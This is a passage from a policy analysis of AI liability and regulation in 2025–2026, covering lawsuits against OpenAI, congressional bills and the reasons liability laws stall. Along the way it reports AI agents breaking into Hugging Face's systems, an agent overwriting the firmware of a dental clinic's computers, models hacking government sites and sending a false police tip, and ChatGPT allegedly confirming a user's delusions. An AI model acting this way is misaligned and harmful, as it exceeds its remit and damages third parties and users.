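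Most of the private suits concern people who used a chatbot and were harmed themselves. One exception is the suit by the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself in August 2025. The estate alleges that ChatGPT had confirmed his delusions about her. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that Soelberg's estate is also suing, in federal court, and that OpenAI has failed to stop that case.

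Adams never agreed to OpenAI's terms of use, so her estate does not face the argument that she broke them. It must instead show that OpenAI owed a duty to someone its user might attack, and that the user's crime did not relieve the company of responsibility. If the estate succeeds, it will help other people harmed by AI they never chose to use.

The alleged stalking victim's case bears more directly on deliberate misuse. The judge's order in April protected her temporarily but did not decide whether OpenAI owed her damages. Her strongest argument may be that the harm was foreseeable once the company knew enough about the man to suspend his account. A developer whose model helps an unknown hacker would have had no such warning, so a ruling for her might do little for the hacker's victims.

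No court has ruled on damages for an agent that acts against its instructions. California's suit and a separate count in Iowa's suit concern OpenAI's agents, but neither state has to prove what OpenAI owes the owner of a damaged computer. The dental clinic whose forty machines an AI agent destroyed would have to prove that. It would have one advantage over the Raines, because overwriting a stranger's firmware is not speech. It could also use the incidents OpenAI has admitted as evidence that developers should expect agents to break into other people's systems. But it would still need to identify the precaution that would have prevented the damage to its own machines.

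Courts are further from testing claims over a catastrophe. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, a loss that OpenAI could easily pay for. If agents shut down a region's power grid, thousands of people might sue at once, many of them for financial losses that negligence law seldom covers. Courts would have to decide which losses to compensate and how to divide a developer's assets among the victims. The nonprofits are asking a judge to act before such a disaster happens, so they have no comparable one to offer as evidence.

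## Liability becomes the alternative to regulation, autumn 2026

In March 2026 the White House warned Congress against open-ended liability for AI companies. Six months later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best way to guarantee safety was to make "the creators" liable for "what they build and generate". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that Bessent thought existing liability laws would work better than new rules. Members of both parties wanted to change those laws, but by early December Congress had not passed a new liability law for AI developers.

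### The political effect of the July attack

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, giving legislators a real example of a danger that earlier bills had treated as hypothetical. Legislators first responded mainly by proposing safety rules. Within days, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers to be able to shut a model down immediately, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). California's vetoed SB 1047 included a similar requirement.

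Senator Mark Warner introduced his AI AGENT Act on 21 July, the day OpenAI acknowledged its agents' role in the attack, and cited the attack in support of the bill. But Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that Warner had published a discussion draft in June, so the attack gave him a new argument for a bill he had already drafted. In September, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler proposed a bill to create federal standards that would help companies identify the agents running on their networks. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, but the bill would push companies bidding for federal contracts to meet them (Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026)).

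Liability got more attention on 30 September, when Senator Josh Hawley held a hearing on "rogue AI". Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, reports that the hearing dealt partly with the Hugging Face attack. By then AI companies had disclosed other cases in which their models had hacked outside systems, including government websites. Hawley argued that an agent is a product. He said that if a company recklessly designs an agent that crashes a hospital's emergency room or shuts down a bank, the people who made it should be responsible.

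Few of the other Republicans agreed with him. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed the need to keep up with China. Democrats focused on mandatory standards and reviews, and Andy Kim of New Jersey argued that Congress could not rely on companies' voluntary commitments.

Hawley did not regard liability as a substitute for rules. He and Richard Blumenthal had combined liability with regulation since their 2023 framework, whereas the administration was now arguing for liability as a reason not to regulate. Blumenthal promoted at the hearing another bill that the two senators sponsor, under which the Department of Energy would test advanced AI systems for dangers such as loss of control.

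### What protection did the companies want?

Bessent accused AI companies of asking the government to protect them from lawsuits. In a CNBC interview on 21 September, he imagined a lab warning of a 10% chance of human extinction and then asking the government to "take the liability off of our hands". He rejected the idea, calling it good business for the companies and "bad business for the American people" (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*).

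Bessent said the companies had tried to obtain this the previous week, but in these remarks he named no company and cited no proposal. Two of their leaders had made public statements that month. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on laboratories to slow down and suggesting that the US government help to make safety standards legally binding and coordinate them internationally. Sam Altman of OpenAI told *Fortune* that governments needed to put guardrails around the technology. As Pringle describes them, both men were asking for regulation rather than immunity.

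The clearest evidence that a frontier developer wanted a liability shield is OpenAI's earlier support for SB 3444, an Illinois proposal to limit claims over catastrophes. Anthropic had opposed the bill. Bessent's accusation therefore has some support in OpenAI's record but conflicts with Anthropic's. After Hawley's hearing, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company wanted federal legislation that "materially raises the safety bar", which leaves open whether it also wanted protection from lawsuits.

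Part of the dispute may come from the phrase "liability shield", which can describe several kinds of protection. Companies that agreed to slow down together might want protection from antitrust suits, since competitors normally may not agree to restrict what they produce. Companies that wanted a single federal standard might want it to override state laws. Neither protection would necessarily stop an injured person from suing for negligence, whereas a law like the Illinois bill would.

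Bessent also assumed that a government that regulates AI takes over responsibility for it. He said the administration could not tell the companies "we absolve you of responsibility", and that they could slow down whenever they wanted. But regulation does not normally relieve companies of responsibility. California, for example, preserved victims' claims in SB 53. Congress could also impose safety duties without shielding anyone from liability.

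His example of extinction also weakens his case, because a company has no reason to fear damages for a disaster that leaves nobody to sue. Liability can still make a company more careful about smaller accidents, and some of those precautions might also reduce the largest risks.

### The argument for existing law

Like Bessent, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, considered existing liability laws more effective than new rules, according to Eastland (2026) in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*. Sacks told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that fears about AI were "becoming a panic".

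Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, gave Hawley's subcommittee a fuller defence of existing law. He said that state tort law and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces, could make AI companies answer for harm. He also said that judges had adapted the common law to new situations for centuries. That adaptability is an advantage over rules that legislators might have to rewrite as the technology changes. But Ohm did not think existing law was enough, and he encouraged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable.

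The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, generally applies to people who break into computers knowingly or intentionally, and prosecutors would struggle to prove this if an AI agent broke in without anyone telling it to. The government's criminal power over AI companies is therefore doubtful when nobody intended an attack, although President Donald Trump said that it already had "tremendous" regulatory and criminal power over them. The law also lets victims sue hackers, but it rules out claims for negligently designed software.

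The law professor Gabriel Weil told Bloomberg that agents could do things that would be crimes if a person did them, "and yet no one could be liable". That is true in some cases but not in general, because a developer that failed to take reasonable care could still be liable for negligence.

If a clerk at the freight company had broken into the dental clinic's network to clear the backlog of bookings and destroyed the clinic's forty computers, the clerk would have committed a deliberate wrong. The clinic could sue the clerk, and perhaps the company too, without proving that the company had been careless, since employers are often liable for what employees do in the course of their work. Because an AI agent did the damage instead, the law recognises no deliberate wrongdoer, and the clinic must prove that a person or company was negligent.

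It may also be unclear whom to blame. Eastland points out that the developer and the business using a model both influence its behaviour, and that courts have decided few cases about how to divide responsibility between them. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said it was unsettled whether developers had a legal duty to secure their models against contributing to harm.

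The administration's earlier proposals are also hard to reconcile with Bessent's principle that creators are liable for what they build. In March it had opposed holding developers responsible when others misuse their models, but under that principle a developer that carelessly lets a criminal use its agent should not be exempt. Most existing liability also comes from state law, which victims and state attorneys general enforce. The administration was therefore relying on a safeguard that it did not control and had asked Congress to limit in part.

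### From a warning to an offer of leniency

Trump's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, was strict at first. On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a false tip to the police during testing, the task force said that "companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. It said it would not tolerate delay or a failure to take responsibility.

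The statement called disclosure an obligation but did not specify a penalty for companies that stayed silent. The legal basis for that obligation was also uncertain. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) reports Ohm's testimony that the law did not require AI companies to report when someone hacked their frontier models or a hostile power exploited them. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report certain serious incidents, but the state enforces that law, and a false tip to the police would probably not qualify.

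On 12 November the task force offered an incentive instead, telling federal agencies to consider limiting companies' "regulatory liability" for cyber incidents for the next 12 months, and possibly longer. An administration official said the agencies' existing standards might be outdated and discourage companies from sharing important information, according to *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026).

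Regulatory liability here means penalties and other action by government agencies. The advice did not change anyone's right to sue, because a federal task force cannot repeal state tort law by advising agencies. Hugging Face or the dental clinic could still have claimed damages, and a state attorney general could have enforced state law. Four days later, California sued OpenAI over the July attack.

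The advice could still help victims indirectly. If companies disclosed more incidents, people might learn who had damaged their systems and obtain evidence for a claim, though they would gain much less if agencies kept the reports confidential.

Whether leniency produces more reports depends on how agencies treat companies that hide incidents. Suppose a developer discovers that its agent has broken into an outside network. If the incident becomes known, the developer expects to pay $50 million in federal penalties and $30 million in damages to victims. If it says nothing, the incident has a 20% chance of coming out anyway. Reporting would cost $80 million, while silence has an expected cost of $16 million, so the developer stays silent.

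If agencies waived the penalty for companies that reported, reporting would still cost the developer $30 million, because victims could sue. Staying silent has an expected cost of $16 million, so the developer would report only if the penalty for concealment rose above $120 million, which would bring the expected cost of silence above $30 million. If agencies instead waived penalties for everyone, the expected cost of silence would fall to $6 million. Leniency is therefore more likely to work alongside the October threat than in place of it.

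The November advice was a change in tone, but it had the same aim as the earlier statement, to get companies to disclose incidents. Eastland calls it a turnaround, though it would be a complete reversal only if agencies also spared companies that concealed incidents. Either way, the administration was reducing one of the legal threats it had said made new rules unnecessary.

### The White House accord

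The administration also obtained promises about precautions in an accord that Trump signed on 29 September with leading AI companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. The accord endorsed outside auditors and safeguards against cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and unintended actions by models. The text, as quoted by Roll Call, makes every company "responsible for developing its own technology safely" and describes "layers of controls and audits" for companies to adopt.

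These measures, much like those in the Illinois safety law, are taken before harm occurs. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but unlike under the Illinois law, no public authority can fine a company for breaking it.

The accord gained deadlines in December. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that, according to the White House, six companies (the five above and SpaceX) had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies have to choose their auditors before they know what standards the auditors will check. Each company might choose the auditor whose approach suits it best.

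A nonbinding promise can still have legal consequences. If a company falsely tells the public that an outside auditor checks its models, the FTC or a state could accuse it of deception. Within days of the accord, the FTC raised the possibility of legal action against AI companies over product safety. In a negligence case, a victim could also argue that precautions endorsed by the whole industry show what a reasonable developer would do. Such a case would come only after someone was harmed, and the company could reply that it never accepted a legal duty to follow the accord.

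### New claims over hacking and other harm by agents

Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October to close the gap in the hacking law. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes the bill as introduced, but Hawley's release, carried by Targeted News Service, says only that the senators had announced it.

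The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and make operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. According to 葉, an operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss through hacking. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The US Attorney General and state attorneys general could bring cases.

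Before publishing the details, Hawley had spoken of liability for "reckless" design. The standard that 葉 describes for developers is close to ordinary negligence. It is easier to prove than recklessness, because a company can act unreasonably without consciously ignoring a risk. Frontier developers routinely test their models' hacking abilities, so most would find it hard to deny knowing about those abilities. The dispute in court would be about which safeguards were reasonable.

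The bill would probably add a federal claim that the dental clinic could bring against the developer, but still require the clinic to show what the developer did wrong. The clinic would have a weaker case against the freight company, which had no reason to expect that an agent clearing a backlog of bookings would break into other people's networks.

The criminal penalties would be a bigger change. Murphy said that executives could face prison if their companies' products caused damage. The threat of prison could deter executives even if their company couldn't pay for the harm it caused. But American criminal law usually requires more than carelessness for a serious offence, and a developer could fairly object to being prosecuted for failing to take steps that experts still disagree about.

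Liability would be hard to apply to models that anyone can download, because users can remove the safeguards. 葉 reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to ban such models, arguing that the models improve transparency and help defenders. Courts would have to decide whether releasing a model with removable safeguards was unreasonable. Many of the strongest downloadable models are Chinese, and an American court may be unable to enforce damages against a developer with no assets in the United States.

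Representative Lori Trahan proposed a stricter standard on 7 October, when she released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act (Targeted News Service). It would hold developers responsible for harm their agents cause even if the developers took reasonable care, according to Stanciuc. Wu (2026) writes in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would make it easier for people other than the agent's user to sue.

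The dental clinic is in this position. The CLAIM Act would help it more than the Hawley and Murphy bill would, because the clinic would not have to show which precaution the developer should have taken. The draft also comes closest to closing the gap Weil described, because the clinic's claim would not depend on anyone having intended the attack or been careless.

Trahan still supported regulation. Her October draft covered the subject that her June draft with Jay Obernolte had left to existing law.

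### Safety duties and federal preemption

Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a different kind of bill and considering a duty of care for developers of the most advanced models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report based on Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks. Developers would have to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some models it considered unsafe, and developers could challenge its decisions in federal court.

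The phrase "duty of care" comes from negligence law, but the negotiators seem to have intended a rule that the government would enforce before any harm occurred. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), they were discussing whether the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps. A company could then break the duty even if its model had not hurt anyone.

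The plan would revive SB 1047's duty of care and its ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, both of which later state laws left out. Leading senators, two of them Republicans, were now discussing both provisions, but the negotiators had not agreed on how much power to give the government or who should test the models. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts, while Cruz spoke of "independent judges".

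The draft would also override state AI laws. The effect on victims would depend on wording the senators had not published. If the bill preserved state tort law, a victim might use a breach of the federal duty as evidence of negligence. If it made federal enforcement the only remedy, victims could have fewer rights than before.

Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, was not part of these negotiations. On 7 October, the day Trahan released the CLAIM Act, Cantwell published a six-principle framework without legislative text. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the National Institute of Standards and Technology would write safety standards, and that developers could not release a covered model until an independent auditor had confirmed that the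 model met them.

Cantwell would also require continuous testing and reports of safety incidents, including "unsafe recursive self-improvement", in which a model develops itself or other models without human instruction. An aide told Roll Call that the penalties were still undecided and could be civil or criminal (*Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). The main change from the state safety laws is that a federal agency would set the standard instead of each developer.

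Anthropic reportedly gave lawmakers a narrower draft bill that would let the government act against advanced models only when they posed an imminent and catastrophic risk, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon. It had asked California for a similar limit in 2024. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports critics' complaint that the bill would let technology companies decide how many deaths were acceptable. Some threshold is hard to avoid if the government can stop a product before it has harmed anyone, but requiring the danger to be imminent could prevent the government from acting while a developer still had time to fix a model. The reported limit on government action would not by itself prevent victims from suing.

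| Proposal | Who would answer | To whom | For what | Standard | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act | Developers and operators of agents | Prosecutors and, in civil cases, victims | Hacking by agents | Reasonable safeguards for developers; knowledge for operators | Bill announced 1 October |
| Trahan's CLAIM Act | Developers | People harmed by agents | Harm caused by agents | Strict liability | Discussion draft |
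| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar's plan | Developers of the most advanced models | Federal government | Failure to guard against catastrophic risks | Reasonable steps, under a duty of care | Draft without published text |
| Cantwell's framework | Frontier developers | Federal government | Failure to meet safety standards | Federal standards, checked by auditors | Principles |
| Anthropic's plan | Developers of advanced models | Federal government | Imminent catastrophic risks | Government may act only above this threshold | Draft given to lawmakers |
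| White House accord | Companies that signed | No enforcing authority | Failure to adopt promised controls | Minimum standards due in January 2027 | Voluntary agreement |

### The next Congress

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Every bill still pending then will lapse, so supporters of the AI LEAD Act, the FRONTIER Act and the autumn proposals will have to reintroduce them. Thune and Cruz will also lose control of the Senate's agenda, which gives them a reason to finish their bill before the new Congress meets.

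The Democrats' published plans emphasize rules more than lawsuits. Cantwell is in line to chair the Commerce Committee again, and her aide told Roll Call before the election that the framework might become several bills, which she hoped would have bipartisan support. Democrats at Hawley's hearing had also asked mainly for mandatory standards and reviews. Trahan's draft gives the new House majority a liability proposal to consider, but she is only one member of the committee that would probably handle it.

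Democrats will need Republican help to pass either kind of law. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Hawley's partnership with Murphy shows that liability can attract support from both parties, though few Republicans at the hearing shared Hawley's view. Klobuchar's negotiations with Thune and Cruz show that safety duties can too, though Democrats would have to accept preemption of state laws as part of the deal.

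The administration's support for liability has so far done little to help the liability bills. Bessent and Sacks argued that existing law was good enough, which is a reason to oppose Hawley's and Trahan's proposals as well as Cantwell's. Before 2026, politicians who wanted liability usually wanted regulation too, while opponents of regulation tended to resist both. In autumn 2026, some opponents of regulation began to praise liability, but they meant liability under existing law, which required no vote in Congress. Through the accord, the administration obtained safety teams and audits, the precautions that ex ante rules usually require, but no legal duty to carry them out.

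## Which explanations fit the record

Lobbying by technology companies does not easily explain why some liability laws passed, or why most bills to protect companies from lawsuits failed. It is still a familiar explanation for the failure of liability bills, and the one Axel Voss gave when the European Commission abandoned the AI Liability Directive. Four other explanations are the tort law already in force, the limited powers of central governments, the order in which laws passed, and politicians' wish for quick results. Each fits some cases well, but it is often unclear from the record which was responsible, because two or more predict the same outcome.

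### Companies, lawyers and victims

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. Members of a large group benefit from its campaign whether or not they contribute, so most don't. A handful of AI developers can easily share the cost of lobbying, but the people AI systems will injure cannot organise because they don't yet know who they are.

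Companies do not oppose every rule, however. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) summarises George Stigler's argument in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that regulation often reflects the interests of the companies it covers rather than those of the public. A company may even welcome a rule that costs it less than it costs its rivals.

Together, these theories suggest that companies will fight open-ended damages harder than rules with predictable costs. Suppose a safety rule would cost a developer $5 million a year, while a liability law would create a 1% chance each year of a $500 million judgment. The average cost is the same, but the developer can budget for the rule, and a single judgment could wipe out a year's profit. Insurers also have few past AI claims to base a premium on.

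The American state laws mostly fit this prediction. Anthropic supported California's SB 53, and OpenAI wanted other states to copy the Illinois audit law. Neither law created new damages claims. But SB 53 does not fit the idea that large companies use regulation to keep out competitors, because its main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

Companies have also spent heavily to fight AI rules. Stan (2026) reports in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that political groups backed by OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz worked to block state rules and defeat the legislators who promoted them. In 2024, Anthropic asked California to make SB 1047 more like a liability law and less like regulation. Some developers evidently fear regulation more than liability.

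### What the lobbying data show

AI companies' spending on politics has risen quickly. Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) reports that Meta alone spent $5.9 million that quarter.

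The growth in lobbying spending came mainly from the newer companies. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI nearly doubled its federal lobbying to $2.22 million and Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million. Google spent roughly $6.5 million and Microsoft roughly $5 million, about as much as in previous years. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* reports these figures from the *Financial Times*.

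AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the 2026 elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). This is almost five times what OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia had spent on federal lobbying since the start of 2024.

None of these totals shows how much companies spent opposing liability. Federal lobbying reports name the bills a company lobbied on but give a single total for all of them, and AI companies also lobby about data centres, chip exports and government contracts. The companies also don't all want the same thing. Anthropic supported SB 53 and opposed the Illinois bill to shield developers from claims over catastrophes, so Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, overstated the case when he told the Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money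 is on the side of no regulation, no accountability".

The timing of the spending is not much more informative. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) connects the industry's court defeats to the $20 million that large technology, social media and AI companies spent on lobbying between January and March. But a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in March, when most of the quarter was over, so that verdict can't explain much of the spending.

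Supporters of AI liability laws have lobbyists too. American injury lawyers usually earn a share of what their clients win, so they gain from new rights to sue. In Olson's terms, they are a small group with a lot at stake whose interests partly match those of a large, unorganised one. Their association, the American Association for Justice, endorsed the AI LEAD Act. Domnick, who represented the association at a Senate forum on AI, told senators, "Without public accountability, there is no safety."

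The lawyers also opposed protection for companies. Lipsen (2025) wrote in *The House version of the “big, beautiful bill” would block consumer protections* that their association was working to remove the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from that year's budget bill. Its allies included more than 250 state legislators from both parties who had asked Congress to reject the moratorium, so the Senate's 99 to 1 vote to remove it is weak evidence of the lawyers' own influence.

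Strong lobbies on both sides could explain why Congress has passed neither liability nor immunity. If so, companies should win more often in Europe, where many countries restrict lawyers from taking a share of damages and companies face no comparable opponent. They did win when the Commission withdrew the AI Liability Directive. *When Less Regulation Means More Complexity* (Nannini, 2025) argues that the withdrawal gave large foreign companies an advantage over European start-ups, which can less easily afford to deal with 27 national liability laws. But the European Parliament had already voted 543 to 6 to make software companies liable for defective products without proof of fault, which suggests that companies cannot block every costly liability law.

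### Existing law as the default

Legislators can more safely go without a new liability law than without a safety testing law, because injured people can still sue for negligence if a liability bill fails.

In a 2025 study for the European Parliament, the law professor Andrea Bertolini argues that a general rule, such as fault-based liability, can cover a new technology and still make claims slow, expensive and unpredictable. If someone invented a time machine overnight and it injured a passenger the next day, a judge could decide the case under ordinary fault-based law. Opponents of new liability rules use this flexibility to argue that no legislation is necessary, a conclusion Bertolini rejects.

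The difficulty of passing any law also favors the default. Farhang (2021), in *Legislative Capacity & Administrative Power Under Divided Polarization*, lists the obstacles a federal bill faces: committees, two chambers, the Senate filibuster and the presidential veto. Opponents need only one of these to stop a bill.

Bills that reduce liability have failed along with those that increase it, as would be expected if inertia protects existing liability law. Congress rejected the moratorium. The RISE Act, which would shield some developers from suits over professionals' use of AI, remained in committee. California's SB 813, which in an early version would have given certified developers a defence in court, stalled in the state Senate. Company lobbying alone would not explain these failures.

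The explanation does not easily account for two laws that passed. Europe already had a product liability law in 2022, and California's courts could already hear negligence claims against chatbot companies in 2025, yet legislators changed the law in both places. Europe's old directive left unclear whether software was a product, so legislators had a specific gap to fill. But American law has the same uncertainty, and Congress has not resolved it.

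### Who controls tort law

National governments in Europe had their own reasons to oppose the AI Liability Directive. According to Nannini, France led the opposition and by October 2024 was telling the other governments that it saw no justification for the directive, which could "do more harm than good". Austria, Belgium and Czechia also had reservations. Czechia pointed out that nobody had produced court cases showing the need for a new law. Even Croatia, the Netherlands and Sweden, which were more sympathetic, considered the text too complex.

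Governments argued most about evidence. Italy, Belgium, Austria and Lithuania said they had no procedure like the one in Article 3, which would have let a victim ask a court for a company's records before suing for damages. They probably objected because Article 3 would have changed how their courts handled ordinary negligence claims. They can't have objected to every kind of disclosure order, because the new Product Liability Directive also lets courts order companies to hand over evidence.

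Bertolini notes that Europe has often failed to harmonise private law, even on proposals as narrow as the Common European Sales Law of 2011. In his view, the AI Liability Directive required a great deal from governments for a small benefit to victims. The United States has a similar division of powers, since product liability there has always been state law. This helps explain why Congress hesitated over the AI LEAD Act, which would create a federal claim.

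Divided powers are a good explanation for the withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive, but they do not explain why legislatures that control their own tort law have also been cautious about liability. California passed two narrow liability bills, AB 316 and SB 243, but its governor vetoed SB 1047, and Rhode Island did not pass strict liability in 2025. Among national legislatures with full power over private law, South Korea's adopted safety duties without new liability, and Brazil's Senate removed most of the strict liability from its AI bill.

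France's position also shows how hard it is to separate this explanation from the default. France questioned the directive partly because national liability laws already existed. A government could give this reason because it thought those laws were good enough, or because it didn't want Brussels to change them.

### When another law comes first

European institutions originally gave priority to liability. In 2017, as Bertolini recounts, the European Parliament paired binding liability rules with voluntary codes of ethics. Two years later, an expert group appointed by the Commission published voluntary guidelines that called for human oversight, technical robustness and transparency. The AI Act then made similar requirements compulsory. Once Europe had binding safety rules, liability began to look like an optional addition.

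Passing the AI Act first may also have taken away the bargaining power of those who supported liability rules. Nannini describes an April 2025 letter to the Commission in which Voss and Brando Benifei recalled that negotiators had removed important safeguards from the AI Act on the promise that the liability directive would cover them. Once the Act had passed, supporters of the directive could no longer withhold support for the Act to make others keep that promise. Both men had a reason to stress the promise because they wanted to revive the directive, but they had also worked on both laws.

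The explanation that liability bills stall because they look redundant fits Europe better than the United States. Congress had passed no AI safety law that could have made the AI LEAD Act look redundant, and SB 1047 was California's first attempt to regulate frontier models. AB 316 is a counterexample because California passed it even though it added little to existing law.

Europe turned against regulation at the same time, which makes the effect of the order hard to measure. Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible for the liability directive, was still defending it in public on the day his colleagues decided to withdraw it, Nannini reports. That suggests the Commission's wider campaign for simpler rules drove the decision. The Parliament changed similarly. In 2020, a member of the centre-right EPP had led its successful effort to request strict liability. By February 2025, the directive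 had divided the internal market committee along party lines, according to Agence Europe's *In European Parliament, right and left at loggerheads*.

### Quick results

One explanation is that politicians pass safety rules because they can claim credit for them before the next election. A legislator who votes for a safety rule can soon point to published plans, incident reports and perhaps fines. A new right to sue gives legislators nothing to show until someone is hurt, and the case may then take years.

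*A New (Republican) Litigation State?* (Burbank and Farhang, 2021) quotes the political scientist Morris Fiorina, who described a related advantage in 1982. A legislature that leaves enforcement to the courts creates work for lawyers. If it instead writes a vague law and leaves the details to an agency, people who have trouble with the agency ask their representatives for help, and representatives can win support by providing it.

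Visible victims should make liability more attractive, since politicians can then offer help to people the public already knows. This explanation fits SB 243, which California passed after parents sued chatbot companies over their children's deaths. It also fits the AI Liability Directive, whose supporters could cite few victims. It does not fit the AI LEAD Act. Bereaved parents told senators their stories shortly before Durbin and Hawley introduced that bill, but the committee never voted on it.

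Legislators rarely admit that they want credit, and they may have better reasons for preferring rules. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) reports that scholars such as Matthew Scherer and Margot Kaminski favour acting before harm occurs, because this can prevent the harm rather than only compensate for it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that only about half of the money paid in American tort cases reaches victims, and that most of the rest goes to lawyers and administration. It describes tort law as reasonably suited to the many ways people will use AI, but as a poor way to govern the development of frontier models.

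A legislator who accepted these arguments would vote for safety rules and leave liability to the courts, and so would one who wanted quick publicity. The content of the laws offers some evidence about motives. California and New York dropped the duties that would have restricted developers most and kept disclosure. If legislators had chosen rules only because they thought rules prevent catastrophes better than lawsuits do, they should have passed demanding ones. The laws they did pass fit better with wanting quick, easy results, although a legislator unsure which precautions work might also start with disclosure.

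### Nine outcomes compared

The table applies the five explanations to nine cases. "Yes" means the explanation predicts the outcome, and a dash means it makes no clear prediction. The column on organised interests assumes that companies block open-ended damages and that trial lawyers block protection from lawsuits.

| Case and outcome | Organised interests | Existing law as default | Divided powers | Order and overlap | Quick results |
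|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Liability Directive: withdrawn | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New Product Liability Directive: passed | No | No | Partly | Yes | No |
| SB 1047: vetoed | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| SB 53: passed | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| AB 316: passed | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |
| SB 243: passed | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI LEAD Act: in committee | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
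| RISE Act: in committee | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | – |
| Moratorium on state AI laws: rejected | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | – |

The withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive, the best-known failure, does not help to choose between the five explanations because all of them predicted it. The columns for organised interests and existing law are identical, so these nine cases cannot distinguish between these two explanations. Each explains six outcomes, but three of those are in Congress, where almost every bill fails. Without those three cases, each of the five explanations accounts for three or four of the remaining six outcomes.

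A future court ruling could help show whether liability bills stall because of lobbying or because legislators rely on existing law. If an appeals court decided that chatbots are not products and that the First Amendment protects what they write, existing law would offer victims much less, and legislators who had relied on it would have a reason to act. If liability bills still failed, lobbying would become the more likely explanation. Records of what companies spent on each bill would also help.

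How much a law would cost companies predicts the American state results better than whether it sets safety rules or liability. Governor Newsom signed SB 53, AB 316 and SB 243, which require fairly little of companies, and vetoed SB 1047 and a strict ban on certain chatbots for children. Governor Hochul insisted that disclosure duties replace New York's ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. Companies may have fought hardest against the expensive bills, or the governors may have worried about jobs and innovation without any lobbying, and the outcomes alone don't show which.

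Cost predicts the European results less well. The Commission designed the AI Liability Directive to interfere with companies as little as possible, yet it failed, while the more demanding AI Act and the new Product Liability Directive passed. The EU later postponed many of the AI Act's duties because of their cost but kept them in law.

### Counting bills and counting rulings

The contrast between stalled liability laws and advancing safety rules depends partly on what one counts. Many of the failed liability bills were in Congress, which has passed almost no AI bills of any kind, so their failure isn't evidence that Congress particularly dislikes liability. The American Action Forum, whose list the Project On Government Oversight cites, found at least 99 AI-related bills in the 2025–2026 Congress and classed about half as attempts to reduce harm.

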